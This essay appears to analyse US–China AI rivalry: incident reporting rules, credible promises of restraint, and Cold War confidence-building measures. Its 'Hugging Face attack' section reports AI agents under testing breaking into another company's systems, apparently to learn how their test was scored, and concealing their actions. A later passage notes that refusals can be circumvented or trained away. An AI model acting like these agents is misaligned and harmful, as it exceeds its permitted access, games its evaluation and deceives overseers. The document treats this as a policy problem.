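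Besides issuing orders, a government can appeal to companies' commercial interests. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, point out that companies have joined restrictive arrangements because members could charge governments more, avoid being shut out of profitable markets, and get public help with the cost of complying.

Weakness at home can help a leader in a negotiation, since a president who says that Congress would never accept more may get better terms. But it also raises the risk that there will be no deal, or that the deal will collapse. Too much freedom at home is also a problem, because a leader who can bind companies with a telephone call can release them just as easily. The Chinese government can command its developers more easily than the American government can, but China has fewer independent institutions that could hold its government to its promises.

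### The Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. VOA reported that the agents also tried to conceal what they had done, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

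Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company did not find until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out. No government could have learned this from OpenAI any earlier.

If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, its staff would have noticed the damage immediately. Chinese investigators might have traced the attack to American computers within days, while officials in Washington honestly denied any knowledge of it. Once OpenAI had worked out what happened, the denial would have looked like a lie. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed to set up in September would not have helped during those nine days, because no American official would have had a warning to send.

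Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents. Only then could they agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. He thinks an agent that gets into websites without permission, in either country, is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would meet Triolo's standard but might fall short of Chan's.

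### What companies have to report

The United States began to build a federal reporting system in 2023, when President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government information about training and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. OpenAI was still calling for mandatory national rules in September 2026, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Later that month, Trump and six technology companies instead signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors.

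US states have gone further. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027. China has no close equivalent, but its general rules on cyber incidents set much shorter reporting deadlines.

| Rules | What they ask of companies | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No general duty on AI developers to report dangerous incidents | – |
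| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |
| California | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | Yes |
| New York, from 2027 | Report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened | Yes |
| China | Report a serious cyber incident within one hour for operators of critical infrastructure, and four hours for most other companies | Yes |

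The Hugging Face attack might not count as a critical incident under California's law. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could still be disputing both conditions after the 15-day reporting deadline has passed.

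Even if the attack did count, both American deadlines would still run only from the moment the company realised what had happened. If that was 20 July, New York's rule would have required a report by 23 July and California's by 4 August, 12 and 24 days after the attack began. A developer that monitors its agents badly therefore gets more time to report. A better rule would require developers to keep usable records of what their agents do, and to report a reasonable suspicion before they have confirmed it. Regulators could also ask every large developer to check its records as soon as a victim reports a major attack. Hugging Face's disclosure would then have prompted those checks on 16 July.

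California's reports go to the state's emergency services office, which may, but does not have to, pass them to the federal government, the only body that can warn China. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so a foreign government would be unwise to assume these rules will last.

China's deadlines look better on paper, but the regulations mainly cover companies whose own networks suffer an incident. It is less clear what they require of a developer whose agent attacks someone else. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Beijing's recent plans also call for AI risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response. These are only planning goals, however, which are weaker than duties with deadlines.

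An outside auditor might discover that a company's test computers could reach the internet before this caused an accident, but an annual audit will not produce a warning within hours. California requires large developers to publish their safety procedures but does not require an independent audit of them. The White House accord provides for auditors but leaves companies free to ignore them. A law that required both publication and independent audits would give foreign governments more reason to believe that companies follow the procedures they publish.

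Officials also need the power to act on a report. Jackson notes that emergency workers have clear authority to cut the electricity to a burning building, but that doing the same to a building suspected of hosting a dangerous agent would be far more complicated. A data centre may serve many customers, and its operator may be unable to tell which customer's system is causing the trouble. Without preparation, officials would have to choose between shutting everything down and letting the damage spread.

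### Using AI well instead of first

The case for absorbing AI well rests on the difficulty of putting ideas into practice. In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon imagines AGI producing a brilliant design for drone swarms. Someone would still have to build the factories and reorganise the armed forces, which takes thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another. He suspects that the largest military gains will go to the country that uses AI to transform its defence industry, and that doing so depends more on the quality of its government and society than on its AI.

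Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) finds a similar pattern in earlier industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in industries such as chemicals, but the United States trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, spread machine tools throughout its economy, and became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this more to the wide use of a general technology, which took decades, than to dominance in any one new industry.

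Jackson builds on Ding's distinction between a sprint to develop advanced AI and a marathon to benefit from it by considering the effect of accidents. He expects frequent incidents, most of them well short of catastrophe, because companies are putting unpredictable agents into systems that are already complicated. He cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. A country that loses the sprint but handles incidents better could end up ahead.

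How much this matters depends on how costly the incidents are. Jackson illustrates the argument with a runner-up whose costs are 5 per cent lower than the winner's. The table adds made-up numbers, with each country gaining 100 a year from advanced AI before costs and the runner-up starting two years late.

| Winner's yearly cost from incidents | Winner's yearly net gain | Runner-up's yearly net gain | When the runner-up's total gain moves ahead |
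|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | After 162 years |
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | After about 4 years |
| 103 | −3 | 2.15 | Immediately |

In the first row, managing risk slightly better barely helps a country catch up. It becomes decisive only if accidents destroy nearly all the value of AI. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less in the happier futures. A country that comes second in one of those would have to catch up by using AI more widely, as Ding argues.

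Either route could reduce the motive for preventive war. In the earlier example, state B had no reason to attack if it expected to keep at least a 37.5 per cent chance of winning a later war. A state that can quickly adopt what others invent may expect to stay above that threshold. Mueller thinks advanced economies and armed forces will need more than a few years to integrate AGI after it arrives, which would give a capable follower time to respond. But if AI itself made adoption much faster, a state with a head start of a few months could still frighten its rivals.

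It is also unclear who would feel reassured. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may expect to put AGI to better use than the Americans who invent it. But Ding has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them. If he is right, Chinese leaders may be calm now because they overrate their country's ability to use AGI, and they could become alarmed when the benefits fail to appear.

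### When competence alarms a rival

A rival might prefer its opponent to be incompetent. In the worked example, B attacks when A's advance would leave B too weak in a later war. If B would be that weak only because A is skilled at turning AI into military power, A's competence causes the attack. This is a serious objection to the third argument, at least when the leading state is the one improving, but a much weaker objection to the first. Preventing escapes and thefts adds little to a country's ability to attack, and a rival that is reassured by American disorder is still exposed to the accidents it causes. A leading state that wants to reassure others should therefore improve its control of accidents before, or at least while, it hurries AI into its armed forces.

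Closer government control of companies can also look like preparation for war. Since 2021 China has required technology companies to tell the government about newly discovered flaws in their products within 48 hours. This could help officials protect Chinese networks, but Microsoft suggested in its *Digital Defense Report* (2022) that the rule probably explained why hackers linked to China were using more flaws nobody else knew about. Chinese officials would be equally suspicious if American companies had to send details of their most dangerous models to the Pentagon.

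Governments can reduce this suspicion by giving the job to a civilian regulator, publishing what it collects, and forbidding intelligence agencies to use the reports for attacks. The United States already has a civilian body for testing AI, CAISI, in the Department of Commerce. Vaynman and Volpe also propose running military AI on distinct hardware or under distinct safety rules, so that outsiders could tell it apart from civilian systems. These steps would give a rival something to check, though they will not convince one that expects the government to override the law in a crisis.

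Other states cannot easily tell whether a country's domestic controls work. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for American nuclear missiles, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had disliked the locks on its Minuteman missiles so much that it set every code to eight zeros. The Air Force disputed this. If Blair was right, even the American defence secretary who ordered the locks did not know how little they did, and a Soviet observer had even less chance of finding out. A country's rules for its AI developers may be just as ineffective in practice.

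A record of honest warnings would be better evidence than a description of the rules. When a government tells a rival that an American AI agent has entered one of its networks, the rival can check its own logs to see whether the warning was early and complete. After several small incidents, it would know something about how quickly American companies notice their mistakes and how soon officials report them. But such a record grows only when accidents happen, and it provides little evidence about a failure more serious than any before it.

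A government's ability to control its AI developers does not make its intentions less hostile. A government with complete control could use their systems to attack more reliably, and a rival would be right to take that into account. But a reputation for good control would also make it much harder for a state to pass off an attack as an accident. A state without that reputation can send agents into a rival's power grid and claim it was unintended, and the victim may hesitate to retaliate because companies are known to lose control of their agents.

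## Restraint: promising not to use a decisive advantage

A government that controls its AI developers still has to convince rival states that it will not use the developers' systems against them. In the worked example on preventive war, state B had no reason to attack if state A could guarantee it 35 per cent of the future. But B knew that A would soon be strong enough to break any such guarantee.

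In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make such a guarantee believable. The promise would cover only the survival of rival states, leaving the United States free to outcompete Chinese companies. Like Mueller, Patell and Guest think a rival's fear of a decisive advantage could start a war, even if AI never provides one.

Patell and Guest argue that a promise from Washington is relevant even though American companies, not the government, are building the most advanced AI, because the government buys from these companies. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Rivals may also see no difference between the companies and the government. After Google's subsidiary DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's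 abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Power that grows and intentions that change

Patell and Guest identify two reasons why a promise made today may not reassure anyone about the future. They call the first the power shift problem. A penalty that would hurt the United States now may hardly matter once AI has made it far stronger and richer. A $1 trillion forfeit is about 3 per cent of annual American output, but it would be only 0.3 per cent if AI made the economy ten times larger. Good behaviour today is also weak evidence of how a country will act later, because it may behave well only while others can still hurt it.

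The other difficulty, called the type shift problem, is that a state's "type" can change. In game theory, a type is a hidden characteristic, which here means how much a state would want to dominate its rivals if it could. Most models of signalling assume that a state's type never changes, but governments change at elections, and leaders may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach.

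Before Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003, he repeatedly sought assurances that the United States would not press for his overthrow, as Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro recount in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. In 2011, under a different president, the United States joined an air campaign against his forces, and rebels killed him that October.

Suppose that B would lose 20 from a war now and 100 from domination by A. B prefers war if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20 per cent. If each American presidential term carries a 10 per cent chance of a leader who would dominate B, the risk is 19 per cent over two terms, so B keeps the peace, but 27 per cent over three, so B attacks. Patell and Guest point out that a promise may therefore need to last only until B has caught up or found some other protection.

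### Four kinds of costly signal

Insincere promises are easy to make, so a state that wants to be believed usually has to put something at stake. James Fearon described two kinds of costly signal in 1997. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more by considering when a state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does later.

A state pays a sunk cost immediately and never gets it back. For example, moving troops to a border during a crisis costs money whether or not the troops fight. A state also has to pay installment costs whatever it does, but it pays them later. If the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Quek estimates the upkeep of one such base in Europe at about $260 million a year.

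A state ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word. For instance, a president who publicly promises to respect China's sovereignty risks angering voters and foreign governments by breaking that promise. A reducible cost is one the state pays now but can partly or wholly recover by doing what it said it would. Quek gives the example of a government building bomb shelters to show it is ready to fight, since the shelters would reduce its losses in a war. To signal restraint, a state could instead leave a deposit that it would lose if it attacked.

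These differences matter a great deal if A is about to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose B cannot tell whether A is restrained or aggressive. Each side would lose 20 in a war now. Domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. B will attack unless A convincingly signals that it is restrained.

| What A does | Payoff to a restrained A | Payoff to an aggressive A |
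|---|---|---|
| Sends no signal, so B attacks | −20 | −20 |
| Pays a sunk cost of 15, and B holds back | −15 | 85, by dominating B |
| Pays a sunk cost of 25, and B holds back | −25 | 75, by dominating B |
| Leaves a deposit of 60, and B holds back | 0 | 40, by dominating B and losing the deposit |
| Leaves a deposit of 120, and B holds back | 0 | 0, by keeping its promise |

A restrained state would give up as much as 20 to avoid a war. An aggressive state would give up as much as 120, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate B later. An aggressive state would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would, so B learns nothing from seeing A accept one. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

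A large enough deposit gives an aggressive state a reason to keep its promise once it is strong. The state would give up a deposit smaller than 100 to dominate B, but with a deposit of 120, domination would leave it 20 worse off than keeping its promise. B still does not know which kind of state it faces, since both would leave the deposit, but it no longer needs to know. The deposit would still deter domination after a change of leader, unless the new leader valued domination more than the deposit.

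In one special case, a deposit could also reveal A's intentions. An aggressive leader may believe that B, if left alone, will build its own advanced AI and become a mortal threat. If that seems worse than war now, the leader will refuse to leave a large deposit, and the refusal will reveal the leader's aggressive intentions.

Tied hands work like a deposit in theory, as long as the penalty for breaking the promise exceeds 100. But it is hard to find anyone who would impose that penalty. American voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to China and won, and foreign governments would have little leverage over a country that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since it may be better to lead an admired country than to rule the world as a tyrant, but they doubt it would be enough.

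Much smaller gestures have reassured rivals when neither side was about to become dominant. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that a gesture builds trust if a state that wants to cooperate would risk it and a state that wants to exploit its rival would not. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. This was reassuring because the Soviet Union would have needed those tanks to invade Western Europe. The same gesture would be less reassuring from a government that expected AI to make it all-powerful, because it could still carry out its plans without the tanks.

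### Taking the option away

A state might avoid these problems by making it impossible for itself to dominate others. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. It could limit what AI systems are able to do, so that none could design an irresistible weapon or carry out a devastating cyberattack. Or it could limit what they are willing to do, so that they would refuse such a request even from their own government. Either kind would fully reassure a rival that believed in it, but four obstacles stand in the way:

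- **Control.** Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and users keep finding ways around the limits. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can also cheaply retrain it to stop refusing.
- **Verification.** A rival would have to check that the systems it knows about have these limits and that no secret systems exist.
- **Useful inventions.** An AI system that never works on weapons may still invent a material or an engine that makes a new weapon possible. Preventing this would mean giving up a great deal of valuable science.
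- **Successors.** A limited system could help to build an unlimited one. It would have to refuse unless its successor had the same limits, and so would every system after it.

The last obstacle is the most troubling because overcoming it could create a new danger. Developers need to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, but a limit that lasts through every later generation would have to resist correction. Someone who knew how to make respect for sovereignty permanent could use the same method to make a much worse principle permanent.

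### What Washington could do now

Patell and Guest do not expect any single measure available today to be enough, but they think several together might be.

Diplomacy is the easiest place to start. American officials could repeatedly explain what they want AI for and stress projects that would also benefit China, such as curing diseases. Through regular talks, they could also learn whether Chinese leaders found these assurances convincing, and renew them after a change of government. But assurances alone are weak evidence of intent because they are easy to make, and American officials have often contradicted them. If the White House declares a race for global dominance, it cannot expect Beijing to believe quieter assurances to the contrary.

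AI developers publish model specifications, which describe how they want their systems to behave. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. It could ask developers to include the same principle in the specifications of American AI systems, especially those the government uses. The government could also restrict access to versions without this principle, audit their use and make any change to the specification public. A determined president could still get around these measures, but doing so would take longer and more people would know about it.

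A state could also make its promise more credible by appointing officials who have argued throughout their careers for restraint rather than for regime change. But foreign governments may know little about these officials, and nobody can be sure how an appointee would behave with far more power than any official has had before.

Other proposals concern secrecy. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive weapons through special access programmes, and the defence secretary can withhold details of some programmes from all but a handful of people in Congress. Patell and Guest suggest removing this power for weapons developed with AI and declaring that the United States would use them only in response to aggression. But the declaration could backfire by convincing China that such weapons were nearly ready.

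Congress could also make it harder for a president to strike first. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to report military action within 48 hours and to end it within 60 days unless Congress approves. But the Obama administration argued that its air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply. The Trump administration also said it did not need approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

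A new law would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might fall outside that definition because it could take an afternoon and involve no soldiers. The rules on covert action also leave a gap, because a president can limit notice of an operation to eight senior members of Congress indefinitely. Patell and Guest want fixed deadlines and notice to more members of Congress.

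China could observe these reforms, since Congress passes laws in public. They would be most convincing if presidents obeyed them in smaller conflicts, before AI raised the stakes. But Congress has not enacted any of the recent bills to reform war powers, and legislators who were more hostile to China than the president would be a poor safeguard.

### Measures that do not exist yet

Alongside measures that could start soon, Patell and Guest discuss building controls into AI chips so that the chips cannot run systems with certain dangerous capabilities. The technology may take several years to develop, but it would let a rival rely on the hardware instead of on American promises. The controls would face the same trouble with useful inventions as any other limit on what AI can do.

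Three other proposals are even more speculative. Patell and Guest say the United States is very unlikely to accept them today, and that it is far from obvious that it should.

An escrow would put the deposit from the example into practice. The United States would hand something valuable to a third party and lose it if it broke its promise. Money is a poor choice, because the United States could wait until it got the money back and then attack. Patell and Guest prefer AI chips. The United States could keep large numbers of them in a country it does not control and use them remotely as long as it kept its promise. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them.

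Nobody knows how large the deposit should be. An amount that Congress would accept today may be trivial to a country transformed by AI. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of something AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects. A very powerful state might take its deposit back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival almost simultaneously, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. Keeping chips abroad would also be risky for the United States, since the host could use them as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

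In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed active shields, defensive weapons that would fire only after detecting an attack, so their owner could not use them to strike first. They would reassure a rival only if they made up much of the owner's arsenal and the owner could not secretly remove their limits or build ordinary weapons as well.

The shield's owner might also fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked. When negotiating how the shield should recognise an attack, each side would favour a test it knew how to cheat. A simpler limit may be more practical. A missile could disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace, which would only require tracking its location.

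The locks on American nuclear weapons show that a state will accept some technical limits on its own arsenal, but an active shield would have to restrain the government itself.

Automatic degradation would punish a first strike by locking or destroying some of the attacker's assets. For example, a switch might cut power to American military data centres as soon as sensors detected an American attack. Patell and Guest note that a cruder version may already exist, because the Chinese hacking campaign Volt Typhoon has kept access to critical American infrastructure. An automatic switch would need to be very hard to fool, since a false alarm could disable a country that had done nothing wrong.

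The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran offers a partial precedent for automatic penalties. If a party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure against Iran in 2025. But the United States faced no comparable automatic penalty when it left in 2018. States have shown that they can set up an automatic penalty against a weaker country, but persuading the strongest country to accept one is much harder.

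Delaney thinks credible promises not to misuse superintelligence are the most important way to reduce the risk of war over AI, and wants to study whether AI could greatly improve lie detection. A reliable test might show that a president was sincere, but it could not be given to a successor who had not yet been elected.

### What experiments show about reassurance

Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, describes an assurance dilemma in coercing another state. A threat works only if the target believes that complying will spare it the punishment. Pauly studies the nuclear negotiations with Iran, whose leaders had to consider whether American pressure would end if they gave way. His thesis, *Stop or I'll Shoot, Comply and I Won't*, finds that threats often fail because the punishment does not depend enough on what the target does. A threat to sabotage a rival's AI projects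 would have the same problem if the rival expected sabotage whether or not it complied.

Cebul and colleagues argue that power makes this harder, because a stronger state can more easily carry out its threats but can also more easily come back with new demands. They tested the idea in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imagined crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers, and promised peaceful relations in return. The researchers randomly varied which country had the stronger forces in the region and whether China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands or had pressed for more.

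Chinese military superiority raised respondents' belief in the threat by about 0.40 points on a five-point scale and lowered their belief in the promise by about 0.18. A record of keeping just one agreement, the deal with Vietnam, had modest effects. It raised belief in the promise by 0.34 points and made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist China's demand.

In this experiment, China had also behaved more aggressively in the version where it broke its deal, so respondents may have been reacting to the aggression. A survey of 1,515 American adults in May 2024 separated the effect of a broken commitment from that of aggression. Respondents read that either China or Japan would announce a massive military build-up in the 2030s, and some also read that this went against the country's earlier commitment to peace. That information reduced belief in the country's future commitments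 by 0.40 points on a four-point scale for China, but by only 0.16 points for Japan, an American ally.

A country that breaks a promise therefore loses some credibility, above all with people who already distrust it. But the broken promise had no clear effect on whether respondents wanted their government to work with China or Japan. This supports Patell and Guest's doubts about tied hands, because a government will not fear for its reputation if others stop believing it but keep dealing with it as before.

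In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of costly signal made a state more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. This is encouraging for escrow, although the experiments tested threats rather than promises of restraint. A small deposit might convince people in an experiment but fail to restrain a state that would gain far more by forfeiting it.

Leaders also differ in how they read the same signal. In an experiment with members of Israel's parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected judgements of a state's resolve. But leaders' general views on foreign policy strongly influenced how credible they found each signal. A gesture that persuades one Chinese leader might therefore fail to persuade another.

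None of these experiments involved a state about to gain overwhelming power, and there are few close historical parallels. Cebul and colleagues point to Otto von Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it in 1866 and later used a series of treaties to calm Germany's neighbours. He was less restrained with France, from which Germany annexed Alsace-Lorraine in 1871. His diplomacy and reputation for restraint helped keep France and Russia from allying against Germany for about two decades, but his successors did not inherit that reputation. They let a treaty with Russia lapse after he left office in 1890, and by 1894 Russia had allied with France.

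### Whether restraint concedes too much

Patell and Guest argue that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, since a war with China would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. This is their reply to an objection many Americans would raise, that the country should not make concessions to a rival merely to calm its fears. During the Cold War, Washington sometimes chose nuclear forces that made the balance more stable over forces that would have improved its chances of winning a nuclear war. Restraint would require the country to give up only the ability to destroy a rival state, which is worth little to a government that does not want to destroy one.

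This answer works well for cheap measures but less well for expensive ones. If a war would cost the United States $20 trillion, a set of measures that reduced its probability from 2 to 1 per cent would be worth up to $200 billion. That would easily justify diplomacy and better oversight, but perhaps not handing over a large share of the country's AI chips.

Another worry, that restraint makes a country look weak, may be misplaced. In the experiment by Cebul and colleagues, China's record of restraint had almost no effect on whether respondents believed its threats.

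The harder problem is that if the United States found a reliable way to bind itself, China could press it to make other promises, such as not defending Taiwan. Patell and Guest think respect for sovereignty is a reasonable demand, but they leave open how to design commitments that rivals could not exploit to extract further concessions. They also leave open how China could make the same promise, which would matter to Americans if Chinese developers took the lead.

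### How sure the rival is

Patell and Guest conclude that if China were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it for domination, restraint would be very hard to demonstrate and might take both a large political effort and technical breakthroughs. If Chinese leaders were unsure, they argue, much weaker measures could be enough to keep China from attacking.

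In the earlier example, B attacks if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance of domination. Suppose modest measures lower B's estimate of the chance that A would use a decisive advantage against it from 70 to 40 per cent. If B is certain that A will gain such an advantage, the chance of domination is still 40 per cent, and B attacks. But if B sees only a 70 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 70 per cent chance that A would be the one to gain it, the same measures reduce the chance of domination from 34 per cent to just under 20, and B does not attack.

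## Confidence-building measures and their record since the Cold War

Modest assurances work best when a rival is still unsure what it faces. Confidence-building measures (CBMs) also address this uncertainty, but mostly by providing facts about the present, such as where an army is and why it has moved. A rival can check such facts more easily than a promise about the future. Governments have tried four main kinds of CBMs since the early 1960s.

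| Kind of measure | What governments do | How it could prevent a war |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Keep a direct line open between leaders or commanders | One side can correct the other's false belief before it leads to an attack |
| Notification | Announce large exercises and troop movements weeks ahead | Routine activity causes less alarm, and unannounced activity stands out |
| Observation | Let foreign officers or aircraft watch | An attacker finds it harder to hide its preparations |
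| Rules of conduct | Agree how ships and aircraft should behave near each other | Fewer accidents force leaders into sudden decisions |

Notification and observation can also give leaders time. A government that expects weeks of warning before an attack does not have to keep its forces ready to fire at the first alarm.

### The hotline

The agreement of 20 June 1963 set up a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, although it is popularly remembered as a red telephone. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that the two governments avoided voice calls because leaders would have relied on hurried translation. Written messages arrived within minutes and still gave leaders time to read them carefully before replying.

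Washington and Moscow used the hotline almost two dozen times during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, in what Israel called a mistake. American carriers sent aircraft towards the ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin, the Soviet premier, that they were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was entering the war.

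Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Johnson responded by moving his fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The hotline let each leader quickly learn the other's intentions, including hostile ones. Neither government has published a full list of the messages, and even a full list would not show how many misunderstandings would have led to fighting without the hotline.

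### Rules at sea

In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The two navies often followed each other at close range, so a captain could easily have mistaken an accident for an attack. According to *Incidents at Sea Agreements*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. They signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

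The U.S.–Soviet incidents-at-sea agreement bars crews from practising attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other navy's passing ships, and from shining searchlights at their bridges. Officers from both navies meet every year to review complaints. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* reports that naval staff settled the terms in only two sessions of nine days each, but left out encounters between submarines at American insistence.

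The agreement faced a serious test in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. According to Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of committing six violations in eight days against the American ship Harlan County, which was monitoring Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review meeting. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the meeting was the place to complain about violations, and that the Soviet Union might treat a postponement as a breach. The Americans went to Moscow on schedule but declined the more lavish entertainment.

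In 1983 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said the agreement had "worked very well". He said that a pattern of harassment stopped after the Americans raised it at the annual meeting, and that the Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Lehman was defending his own navy's agreement and gave no count of incidents, but the specific changes he described on both sides are better evidence than general praise.

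The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union helped because neither navy wanted a collision. But in February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American ships Yorktown and Caron in the Black Sea to drive them out of waters that Moscow claimed. The agreement was a code for avoiding accidents on the high seas, and it could not settle the two governments' dispute over the right to sail there.

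### Announcing exercises

An army on exercise looks much like an army about to invade. Soviet and allied troops held exercises in Czechoslovakia weeks before they occupied it in August 1968. In 1973 Egypt disguised its preparations for war as manoeuvres. Israel had called up reserves at great expense that spring for an attack that did not come, and in October it mistook Egypt's preparations for another exercise.

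European governments developed confidence-building measures in three steps. Thirty-five countries signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* describes the Act's measures as modest. Within the Soviet Union, they covered only a strip 250 kilometres deep along the European borders. The Stockholm Document of 1986 extended the area to the Ural Mountains, and the Vienna Document, which dates from 1990, later lowered the thresholds for notifying other states of military activities.

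| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of an exercise | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Size that requires notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Size that requires observers | None; invitations are voluntary | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections a state must accept | None | Three a year | Three a year |

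The Stockholm negotiators spent their first eighteen months arguing over whether to adopt general declarations, as Moscow wanted, or specific duties. They reached agreement only after the Soviet Union agreed in late summer 1986 to allow inspections on its territory. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, and the other could not refuse. Up to four inspectors could enter within 36 hours of the request and spend 48 hours looking around. Governments also had to list exercises with more than 40,000 troops in a calendar issued the year before, and announce those with more than 75,000 two years ahead. A country that kept these rules could not gather an invasion force in Europe and pass it off as training. In August 1987 American officers carried out the first inspection, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

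To see how notification helps, suppose that one in twenty large troop gatherings is the start of an attack, and that governments announce 95 per cent of their genuine exercises but only 20 per cent of the gatherings that precede an attack. A neighbour that sees an unannounced gathering should put the chance of an attack at 46 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for an announced one. If governments announced only half of their genuine exercises, the chance of an attack after an unannounced gathering would fall to 8 per cent. A government can therefore make unannounced gatherings a weaker warning by leaving harmless exercises unannounced for years before it attacks.

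### Watching from above

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, lets its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory, and any member can obtain copies of the pictures. *Enhancing military confidence between NATO and Russia* notes that most European members do not have enough spy satellites, and that they can use these pictures in diplomacy because they are less secret than satellite images. Members made more than 1,500 flights before the United States withdrew in November 2020, citing Russian restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia. Russia left the following year.

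Satellites also let states check each other's forces, without anyone's consent. In the late 1950s, American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. In September 1961, largely because of photographs from the first spy satellites, they cut their estimate of the actual force to between 10 and 25. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) argues that satellites ended the ignorance of the early Cold War by providing this kind of information. But the information that reassured Washington also exposed Soviet weakness, and Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for it.

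Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, tested whether reconnaissance satellites make war less likely, using data on pairs of states between 1950 and 2010. Pairs in which either state had these satellites were significantly less likely to have a military dispute with many casualties, and the effect was especially strong when both had them. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they report that the result holds after allowing for differences in power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

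They attribute it to the unusual openness of spying from space. A country that discovers a spy in its defence ministry can expel him, but it can do little about a satellite overhead. An attacker therefore knows that it will probably lose surprise, and the defender has less reason to strike first out of fear.

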